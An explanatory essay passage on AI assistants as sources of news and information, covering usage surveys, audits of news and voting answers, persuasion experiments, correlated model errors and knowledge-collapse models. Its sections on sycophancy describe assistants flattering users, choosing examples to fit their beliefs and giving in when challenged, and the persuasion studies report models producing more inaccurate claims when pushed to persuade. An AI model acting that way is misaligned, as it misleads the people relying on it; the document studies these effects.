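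Use has grown quickly since then. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, has surveyed the same six countries each year. The table combines the institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) with the latest results, which *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) summarises.

| Used generative AI in the past week | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
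|---|---|---|---|
| For any purpose | 18% | 34% | 51% |
| To get information | 11% | 24% | 38% |
| To get news | 3% | 6% | 9% |

"Getting information" is a broad category. In 2026, 24% had researched a topic with AI, 20% had asked for advice and 18% had asked factual questions. Across nine countries, 57% had seen an AI-written answer or summary in their search results that week, so more people now come across AI answers while searching than by asking an assistant for facts.

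Estimates of how many people use AI for news or politics vary a lot. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts weekly use for news at 10% worldwide, and only 1% call a chatbot their main source. In a survey by Ofcom, the British media regulator, one in five people used AI to access news (Ponsford, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*, 2026). Two in five Americans told the National Conference on Citizenship that they had used AI to look up election information (Schaul and Duncan, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, 2026). Different wording probably explains much of the range, as it did in Britain in 2024. People may differ on whether they count the summaries above search results as AI use.

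People who get news from chatbots tend to follow the news closely already. Reuters Institute figures show weekly use of 18% among the keenest followers of news and 7% among people who check it once a day. Use is also higher in the youngest age group (17%) than in the oldest (5%).

According to Simon, 75% of people who ask assistants factual questions trust the answers, but trust doesn't seem to be why they ask. When asked why they use AI, 64% of people said it gave them faster and easier answers, and only 21% said it gave them more reliable information than other sources.

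### Audits of news answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is one of the largest international audits of AI assistants' answers about news. It was published by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and their journalists rated 2,709 answers. They marked each answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues with accuracy, sourcing, context, separating fact from opinion, and any slant it added to the broadcaster's reporting.

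The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems, such as a claim that the cited page did not support, were the most common and affected 31% of answers. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly in sourcing, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants.

The organisers chose questions that audiences had asked, but added an instruction to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Few people would include that instruction, and it gave the assistants an extra way to fail. The raters also worked for organisations that compete with assistants for readers, although that doesn't mean they judged unfairly.

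How often answers went wrong depended heavily on the question. Not counting sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, a toll that was still changing. If 80% of people's questions were as easy as the World Cup one and the rest as hard as the earthquake one, the overall rate would be about 17%. With the proportions reversed, it would be about 39%. An audit's average therefore depends on which questions it includes, and nobody knows how closely those match what people ask.

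The BBC had run a smaller audit a few months earlier. Between the two audits, the share of answers in the BBC's sample with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. The companies have since replaced the models that the broadcasters tested, so the 45% figure is out of date. The EBU was still citing it in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

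### Audits of voting questions

Someone who believes a wrong answer about how to vote, such as a wrong deadline, may lose their vote. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, several organisations tested how well assistants handled voting questions.

Innovating for the Public Good, an American nonprofit, commissioned tests of seven products, including two AI features of Google Search. The questions used the exact wording of searches that Google suggests as people type. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of the October answers about voting rules were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and that 5.9% could have made a voter miss a deadline, skip a required step or turn up on the wrong day. Claude was outdated or wrong in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one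 in ten.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies disinformation, had run a similar audit in June. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) describes how ISD consulted current and former election officials and wrote 15 questions for each of ten states. Analysts then compared the answers of six models with official sources. In English, 71% of answers were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete, and 12% were outdated or wrong. GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, got 89% fully right and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 got 64%, so both audits put ChatGPT well ahead of Claude. In Spanish, only 55% of answers were accurate and complete.

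ISD's figure of 12% for answers that had the potential to mislead voters probably understates the problem, because its scoring rules label an answer "incomplete" when the main point is right but a voter who followed it could have a ballot rejected or miss a deadline. The choice of states pushes the figure up, since ISD picked ones with recent rule changes or lawsuits over the rules, where models were most likely to be out of date. ISD also asked each question only once, and reached five of the six models through the interface for software developers, which may lack safeguards that the companies build into their apps.

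ISD also asked leading questions built on false claims, such as claims about voting machines. No more than 4% of any model's English answers endorsed the false claim. The assistants were better at rejecting well-known falsehoods than at giving complete instructions for voting in a particular state, perhaps because fact-checkers have written so much about those falsehoods.

The Washington Post set a harder task in October, asking six chatbots to write a voter guide for an address in every US county. Schaul and Duncan report that the chatbots invented a Senate race in Missouri and, 48% of the time, failed to say which congressional district the address was in. ChatGPT made some of the errors, although OpenAI had by then added registration deadlines and polling places from the nonprofit Democracy Works, according to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026).

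The definition of an error affects these results as much as the choice of questions does. The table gives two error counts for each of four audits, one using a narrower definition and one a broader definition. The figures for Forum AI's audit, which covered ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, come from Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

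| Audit | Narrower count | Broader count |
|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC, news | 20% had significant accuracy issues | 45% had a significant issue of any kind |
| Forum AI, elections | 36% had a factual error | 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, voting rules in English | 12% were outdated or wrong | 29% were outdated, wrong or incomplete |
| Gardner, voting rules | 5.9% could mislead a voter | 13.9% were outdated or wrong |

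In every audit, the broader count is a little over twice the narrower one, so two headlines about the same audit could differ about twofold and both be accurate. The narrower counts are more relevant to the accuracy of what the public believes, because a reader can still form a correct belief from an answer with a bad link.

### Whether people open the sources

People could catch some of these errors by opening the pages an assistant cites, but they seldom do. They click a Google result about half as often when an AI overview appears, though this may be partly because Google shows overviews for simple questions, which need no further reading.

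Evidence on how often people check chatbot answers is mostly self-reported. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026). In the Reuters Institute's survey of 27 countries, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from chatbots to news sources, which is more than four in ten of the 9% who used chatbots for news. These users follow the news closely, and people tend to exaggerate how often they check things. People who click through from chatbots were more likely than those who click through from search engines or social media to say they wanted to verify the news or find out more about the source.

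Suppose 14 of every 100 answers are wrong and people open a source for 8 of every 100, roughly as they do with Google's overviews. If they chose those 8 at random, they would check about one of the 14 wrong answers. People probably check doubtful answers somewhat more often than that, but Steyvers and colleagues found that people are poor at telling which answers are doubtful.

Opening the source does not always expose the error either. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine claims in Google's overviews, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Most of those claims lacked a citation, and a few were made up. The Washington Post traced many errors in its voter guides to websites that seemed to have used AI themselves, so a reader who followed the link would have found the same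 mistake.

Asking a chatbot again takes less effort than opening a web page. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy, told NPR that chatbots usually give a better answer if the user tells them to look at the evidence and try again. Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% ask follow-up questions, though many of them probably want more detail rather than to check the answer.

### From an error rate to what the public knows

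Whether assistants with a 14% error rate make the public more or less accurate depends on what they replace. Yamil Velez, a political scientist who studies AI and voters, made this point to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), noting that most voters won't spend hours researching their options at the county clerk's office. He said that a year earlier he would have told voters to rely on an internet search instead, but that AI tools had since become more accurate.

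In an invented example, 100 people in one town ask an assistant for the voter registration deadline, and 85 get the right date. Without the assistant, 50 of them would have used a search engine, and 40 of those would have found the right date. The other 50 would not have looked it up; 20 of them remember the date correctly, 5 remember a wrong one and 25 don't know it. In a second town, without an assistant, 90 of 100 people would have found the right date on the election office's website, and 4 of the other 10 would have remembered it.

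change in accuracy = accuracy with the assistant − (share who would have looked × their accuracy + share who would not × accuracy from memory)

first town: 85% − (0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40%) = 25 points higher

second town: 85% − (0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 40%) = 9 points lower

The assistant makes the same number of mistakes in both towns. In the first town, the number of people with a wrong date is 15 with or without the assistant, so the whole gain comes from people who would otherwise have had no answer. In the second, the assistant replaces a better source.

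The calculation assumes people accept whatever the assistant tells them, which is roughly what people did in the experiments when they gave it the whole question. The calculation also leaves out how sure people are. Someone who knows they don't know the deadline may still ring the election office, but someone who got a wrong date from an assistant probably won't.

Simon reports that people who use AI for information say they now use news sites less and have cut back even more on search engines, so search is probably the main source to compare with assistants. The British team's trial found little difference between assistants and search in what people learned about four political issues.

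In July 2026, NPR compared chatbots with search engines, with help from NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. They tested six chatbots and four search engines with two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. One question asked neutrally whether the event had happened, and the other assumed that it had, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

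The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They left a false story entirely unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, but the AI summaries above search results did so more often than the ordinary results. Google's summaries mostly debunked the stories, and Bing's mostly did not. Google objected that such questions are rare. Bing no longer shows a summary for the questions NPR sent to Microsoft as examples of failures.

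NPR graded search engines leniently. It counted a page of results as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically, so a page passed even if its only good link was near the bottom. Most people click one of the first few results, and many would have missed a good link further down. The chatbots' advantage on these stories is therefore probably larger than NPR measured.

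That advantage may not extend to other subjects. New propaganda often creates a data void, so a search engine has little good material to show. For voting rules, the official page is usually easy to find, so an assistant has less room to improve on search and more room to do worse. The audits of voting answers did not test what people would have found with a search engine, so they can't show whether voters who asked an assistant were worse off.

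The share of people who would not have looked at all is harder to estimate. Few of Hesselmann's respondents in Berlin said they usually left a hard question unanswered, but that covers only questions they had already come up against. Most people use AI because it is quick and easy, which suggests that they would not have bothered to look up some of their questions before. If so, even a fairly unreliable assistant could raise accuracy on those questions.

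## What AI assistants do that earlier sources did not

The example of the two towns treated the assistant as just another source with an error rate. An error rate doesn't capture that assistants also write each answer for one person, argue back, and work through the user's own problem. Hundreds of millions of people rely on a few models. Those models learned much of what they contain from websites that may now be losing readers to them. None of this is entirely new, and earlier versions of these things give some idea of how much they are likely to matter.

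### Answers that fit what the person already thinks

Researchers use the word *sycophancy* for an assistant's tendency to agree with users or flatter them even when that makes its answers less accurate. It probably comes from training models on which answers people prefer, since people tend to like hearing that they are right.

An assistant can mislead people in this way without giving a single false answer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats sycophancy as a bias in the evidence people see. In an invented example, Priya is trying to work out the rule behind some numbers. She thinks it might be "even numbers", but the true rule is "any whole number", and to begin with she gives each a 50% chance. She tells an assistant her idea and asks for three more examples. It picks 8, 14 and 22 because they fit. Three random whole numbers would all be even only one time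 in eight, so Priya, who thinks the examples are random, now considers her own rule eight times as likely as the other:

confidence in the wrong rule = 8 ÷ (8 + 1) = 89%

Priya's arithmetic was right and the examples were genuine, but the assistant had picked them to fit her idea. A random sample would have included an odd number seven times out of eight, and she would then have dropped the idea at once.

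The paper's experiment also asked people to find the rule behind some numbers. Among 105 people who used GPT with its default behaviour, average confidence rose by 5.4 points between the first and third rounds (plausible range about 1 to 10). Some of that rise may have come from practice, since the comparison is between the same people before and after. A 2025 paper by Rathje and colleagues, cited in *Pander Score* (2026), also concluded that sycophantic AI increases overconfidence.

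An AI assistant can write arguments supporting a belief that only one person holds. Advisers have told clients what they wanted to hear, and partisan newspapers have always chosen facts to please their readers. But a newspaper has to please many people at once, so most readers will find something unwelcome in it. Search engines came closer to answering one person, since a search for "engineered famine" often turned up pages that shared the searcher's assumption. They could only find pages that somebody had already written, though.

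Assistants rarely endorsed the false claims in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's leading questions about elections, which is fairly reassuring evidence about well-known public falsehoods. Sycophancy may do more harm on private questions, such as whether a business plan is any good, because no fact-checker has written about them.

### Persuasion by volume

Some people will use assistants to deliberately change other people's minds. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 models, which were told to argue for a particular position. People rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. GPT-4.5 moved people by 6.9 points with a 200-word message and by 10.5 points in a conversation.

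Telling the models to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the only instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. Giving them information about each person's views and background added only about 0.4 points, though many people worry that AI will persuade by exploiting personal data.

The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims, mostly with an AI that could search the web, and rated 81% as accurate. The methods that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The table compares the average conversation with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions. Its last two rows can be calculated from the two above them.

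| | Average conversation | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in agreement, in points | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Checkable claims | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16% | 30% |
| Accurate claims | 4.7 | 15.8 |
| Inaccurate claims | 0.9 | 6.8 |

In the most persuasive conversations, people saw over three times as many accurate claims and over seven times as many inaccurate ones. The inaccurate claims were probably a side effect and not what persuaded people, because telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. A model that has to produce 22 claims in a few minutes may run out of accurate ones.

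People can do this too, but not as fast. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders. Ordinary people shifted opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite debaters (four of them world champions) by 8.3, and the models by about 13. When the researchers made the AI write messages of about 50 words and wait a minute and a half before sending them, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

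Listeners were poor judges of a persuader's accuracy. There was almost no correlation (0.05) between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether listeners thought the persuader had made things up. People felt they had learned a lot from false claims as well as true ones. Someone could leave such a conversation better informed on some points, misinformed on others, and more confident about all of them.

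Five to ten months later, the AI's 12.9-point effect had shrunk to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. These were also single conversations with paid volunteers, and the models were instructed to argue for one side, unlike ordinary assistants. The findings are better evidence of what a campaign could do with a chatbot than of what happens when someone asks one about tax policy.

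Persuasion could also leave people better informed, because it works by giving them information. It did so in the British trial that compared assistants with search engines. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. The relevant comparison is with the leaflets and speeches people would otherwise have got, which are often selective or misleading.

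### The same mistake for everyone

Different sources' mistakes, like different people's, largely cancel out only if they don't lean the same way. Suppose someone checks a yes-or-no question with three sources, each of which is wrong 10% of the time, and goes with the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when two or three of them are wrong at once:

3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 2.8%

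If nine sources are each wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong less than one time in a thousand. But if they all make the same mistakes, the majority will be wrong 10% of the time, however many sources there are.

Language models learn from much of the same text, so they pick up many of the same errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models tested got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. Each of those 160 questions had nine wrong options, yet all 37 models chose the same wrong option on one question, and 36 of them did on six others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same errors as each other. Better models make fewer mistakes, but asking a second one may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

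Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked 15 models to judge whether statements were true. They use this formula for how often two models both accept a false one:

both wrong = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated. For the models' written answers, ρ was about 0.25. If two assistants each accept 10% of false statements, both will accept about 3.3% of them (0.01 + 0.25 × 0.09). So a second assistant would catch about two-thirds of the first one's errors, compared with nine in ten if the errors were unrelated.

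That is still a useful check, but choosing a second model from a different company may not improve it much. When Gorbett's team read the models' judgements from their internal activity, pairs from different families made less correlated errors than pairs from the same family. But both models accepted a false statement almost as often in different-family pairs (8.9% of the time) as in same-family pairs (9.8%). Larger panels add less than their size suggests, since a study that Gorbett and colleagues cite found that nine leading models were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

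A household with one encyclopedia had no second opinion, and when a country had two or three television channels, most people saw the same news. Malawian students shared a false belief about HIV that their textbook had probably encouraged. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) describes the power to decide what knowledge spreads as "once again" concentrated in a few institutions, now often private companies.

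Assistants differ from printed books in two ways that may help. Their answers vary, so one person can get a mistake that the next person doesn't, as happened with the two descriptions of a bleed on the brain. A bad textbook may also stay in classrooms for years, while a developer can correct an assistant's error for everyone at once, though an update can give everyone a new error just as quickly.

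### Fewer readers for the sources

Assistants learned much of what they contain from people who wrote for free, and the websites those people wrote for have been losing visitors. The Signpost (2026), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors, cites an estimate from the analytics firm Similarweb that Wikipedia's monthly visits fell by 1.1 billion, or 23%, between 2022 and 2025. The Wikimedia Foundation, which owns Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that people were viewing about 8% fewer pages than in the same months of 2024, according to Pew Research Center.

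The foundation attributes the fall to AI chatbots and search summaries. The Signpost's writer is sceptical, and thinks younger people have stopped reading articles and prefer to scroll through fragments. Both are probably right to some extent. Lyu and colleagues, whose study Acemoglu's team cites, found that people read and wrote less on Wikipedia in the subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute for it. A general change in reading habits wouldn't explain why activity in those subjects declined more.

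According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*, the Wikimedia Foundation fears that fewer visitors will mean fewer volunteers and donors. Losing readers doesn't immediately make articles less accurate, but Wikipedia's editors generally start out as readers, and someone has to notice an error before anyone can fix it.

The other much-studied case is Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions in public. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) cites a finding by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues that questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites and to places with restricted access to the chatbot. The knowledge may not be disappearing, since programmers may be solving the same problems in private chats, but the next person with the same problem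 can't read those chats.

The sources that remain public may also become less independent. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and bases an article on its list. An assistant may later use that article as a source, and software that detects AI writing won't flag it, because a person wrote it. Writers who relied on Google's top results caused a similar problem, but AI makes such articles much easier to produce.

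Newspapers are the nearest precedent, since they lost readers first to television and then to the web, both of which repeated much of their reporting. Snyder and Strömberg's results suggest that when local papers wrote less about a member of Congress, television did not make up for it.

### Models of knowledge collapse

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, built a mathematical model of how far this could go. The model separates general knowledge that is useful to everyone, such as how a disease works, from specific knowledge about one case, such as a patient's symptoms. It assumes that specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge, and that a doctor who works hard on a case produces some of both. The doctor benefits from solving the case but gains almost nothing from adding to what all doctors know.

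An AI that gives good advice on each case makes the doctor's own effort less worthwhile. As doctors put in less effort, they add less to general knowledge, which goes out of date as the world changes. In simplified notation, general knowledge follows this rule from one period to the next:

next knowledge = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ (current knowledge + what people add) + rate of change in the world)

If current knowledge is 4, people add 4 and the rate of change is 0.125, next period's knowledge is 1 ÷ (1/(4 + 4) + 0.125), which is 4 again. If AI halves what people add, knowledge gradually falls to about 3.1, a loss of about a fifth.

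When general knowledge falls, effort becomes less rewarding, so people cut it again. Whether knowledge can collapse depends on how sharply they respond, which economists call the elasticity of effort. In the model, the threshold is an elasticity of 4, where a 10% fall in the reward for effort cuts effort by about a third. Below the threshold, knowledge settles at a lower level. Above it, a community that starts with too little general knowledge loses all of it, and if the AI is accurate enough, every community does. In both cases, more accurate AI helps people up to a point and then starts to harm them.

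The collapse is therefore conditional, although social media posts presented it as certain. Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate how elastic people's effort is, which Kallel and El Louadi regard as the crucial unknown. Doctors have to pass exams however good an assistant is, so their effort should be less elastic. The assumption that specific advice is worthless without general knowledge also seems too strong for everyday facts. Someone who doesn't know how antibiotics work can still benefit from being told correctly that they won't cure a cold.

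Three things would make collapse less likely in the model:

- People could pool what they learn more effectively, which always helps.
- Regulators could make the AI's advice deliberately less precise, perhaps after a temporary ban, so that people had a reason to keep learning. Kallel and El Louadi think this politically unrealistic.
- AI could produce new general knowledge itself, in which case knowledge would never fall to zero.

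AI has already settled open conjectures in mathematics. Discovering new things is harder in areas where a computer can't check the answer. An assistant can't work out by reasoning alone what a city council decided last night, so somebody still has to attend the meeting or publish the minutes.

Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, worries that knowledge will become narrower. In his model, people choose between learning from the full range of knowledge and learning more cheaply from an AI that leaves out whatever is rare. When AI is 20% cheaper, public beliefs end up 2.3 times further from the truth than when it costs the same. The effect is smaller if people quickly notice that rare knowledge is valuable, and larger if each generation assumes the narrower knowledge it inherits is complete. In reality, people can also ask an assistant for rare possibilities, if they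 think to do so.

Copying from an assistant does less harm if people notice when a copied answer fails. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues of *Rogers' paradox*, in which copying takes little effort but leaves a population no better off, because fewer people find things out for themselves. The AI in the simulation learned from the population, and the paradox held, but it disappeared when people could override the AI and learn for themselves after a copied answer had failed. People can do this only if they know the answer failed, and Jones and colleagues argue that such feedback is rare in daily life.

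Specialised sources might also help. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues conclude from another model that replacing several specialised systems with one global system makes people's beliefs less accurate on at least one subject.

### Handing over the reasoning

An encyclopedia can explain how mobile phone contracts work, but an assistant can also work out which of three contracts is cheapest for someone who calls Nigeria twice a week. Accountants, doctors and lawyers have always applied general knowledge to individual cases, but they are expensive and each covers one field, so most people usually did this reasoning themselves.

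The Turkish maths students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse once it was gone, which is some evidence that people can lose skills or fail to gain them this way. In an experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues that Kallel and El Louadi describe, people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker connections between brain areas than people who wrote alone. They also did worse when they later had to write unaided. Most of them could not quote from their essays afterwards, which is unsurprising since they hadn't written the sentences themselves. The study was small, and neuroscientists disagree about whether weaker connections mean any impairment.

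People may put the effort they save on one task into another. Kallel and El Louadi cite a field study in which customer support staff solved problems faster with an AI assistant, and the least experienced gained the most. Such gains could either free people to learn more or remove the need to learn, and a study of how fast people work doesn't show which.

The main danger to accuracy when people hand over reasoning is that they can no longer check it. Someone who sees only which phone contract an assistant recommends has to trust it, whereas she would probably notice if a price looked wrong when comparing the contracts herself.

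### Answers at the user's level

Assistants can also make knowledge available to people who could not use it before. In the simple model from the beginning, people learn a fact when their interest exceeds the effort it takes. Suppose a graduate and someone who left school at 16 both have an interest of 0.3. An article written for graduates might take the graduate between 0 and 1 units of effort per fact, spread evenly, and the other person twice as much. The graduate learns 30% of the facts and the other person 15%. An assistant that explains each fact in words the reader already knows could raise the second figure to 30%.

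A search engine helps people find an article but doesn't make it easier to understand. Books for beginners and good teachers adapt to their readers, but a book's writer has to guess what readers don't know, and few adults have a teacher to ask. Wikipedia helped the weaker Malawian students most, even though it did not adapt to them. But longer conversations with a political chatbot seemed mainly to help people who already felt able to understand politics, so plainer explanations may not be enough for people with little confidence or interest.

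It also helps that people can ask an AI assistant what a sentence meant, whereas an encyclopedia reader who doesn't understand one may give up. Such exchanges may also make people more curious, as BallotBot seemed to do in California.

Users can also challenge an answer and get a correction on the spot, which no newspaper offers. This helps only if the assistant checks the evidence again instead of giving in. For example, an assistant might get 90 of 100 questions right, and users might object to five of the ten wrong answers and nine of the right ones. If the assistant rechecks properly, it corrects the five and keeps the nine, so 95 answers are right. If it gives in every time, it corrects the five but spoils the nine, so only 86 are right. A user who gets an apology and a new answer can't easily tell whether the assistant rechecked the evidence or gave in.

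### Raising what nobody asked

People who are sure of a wrong answer rarely look it up, as the Malawian students showed, but an assistant could raise the subject unprompted. Newspapers and television also told people things they hadn't asked about, but they told everyone the same things. An assistant could choose what to raise with each person, as a good doctor does when asking a patient with a sore knee about smoking.

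A rough calculation suggests this could matter. Suppose assistants raised such a point with 30 of every 100 people who were sure of a wrong answer. If those 30 responded as people in Malawi did when researchers told them the facts, about 4 to 15 of them would end up with the right answer. In the earlier example, only two in 100 looked up the answer unprompted.

The typical assistant in the study by Sturgeon and colleagues did not volunteer a correction even when the user had stated the false claim in the conversation. Assistants that often volunteered corrections would also annoy people, and some would switch the feature off. Developers would have to decide which false beliefs deserve an interruption, much as newspaper editors decide what goes on the front page, but users could not all see those choices as newspaper readers can.
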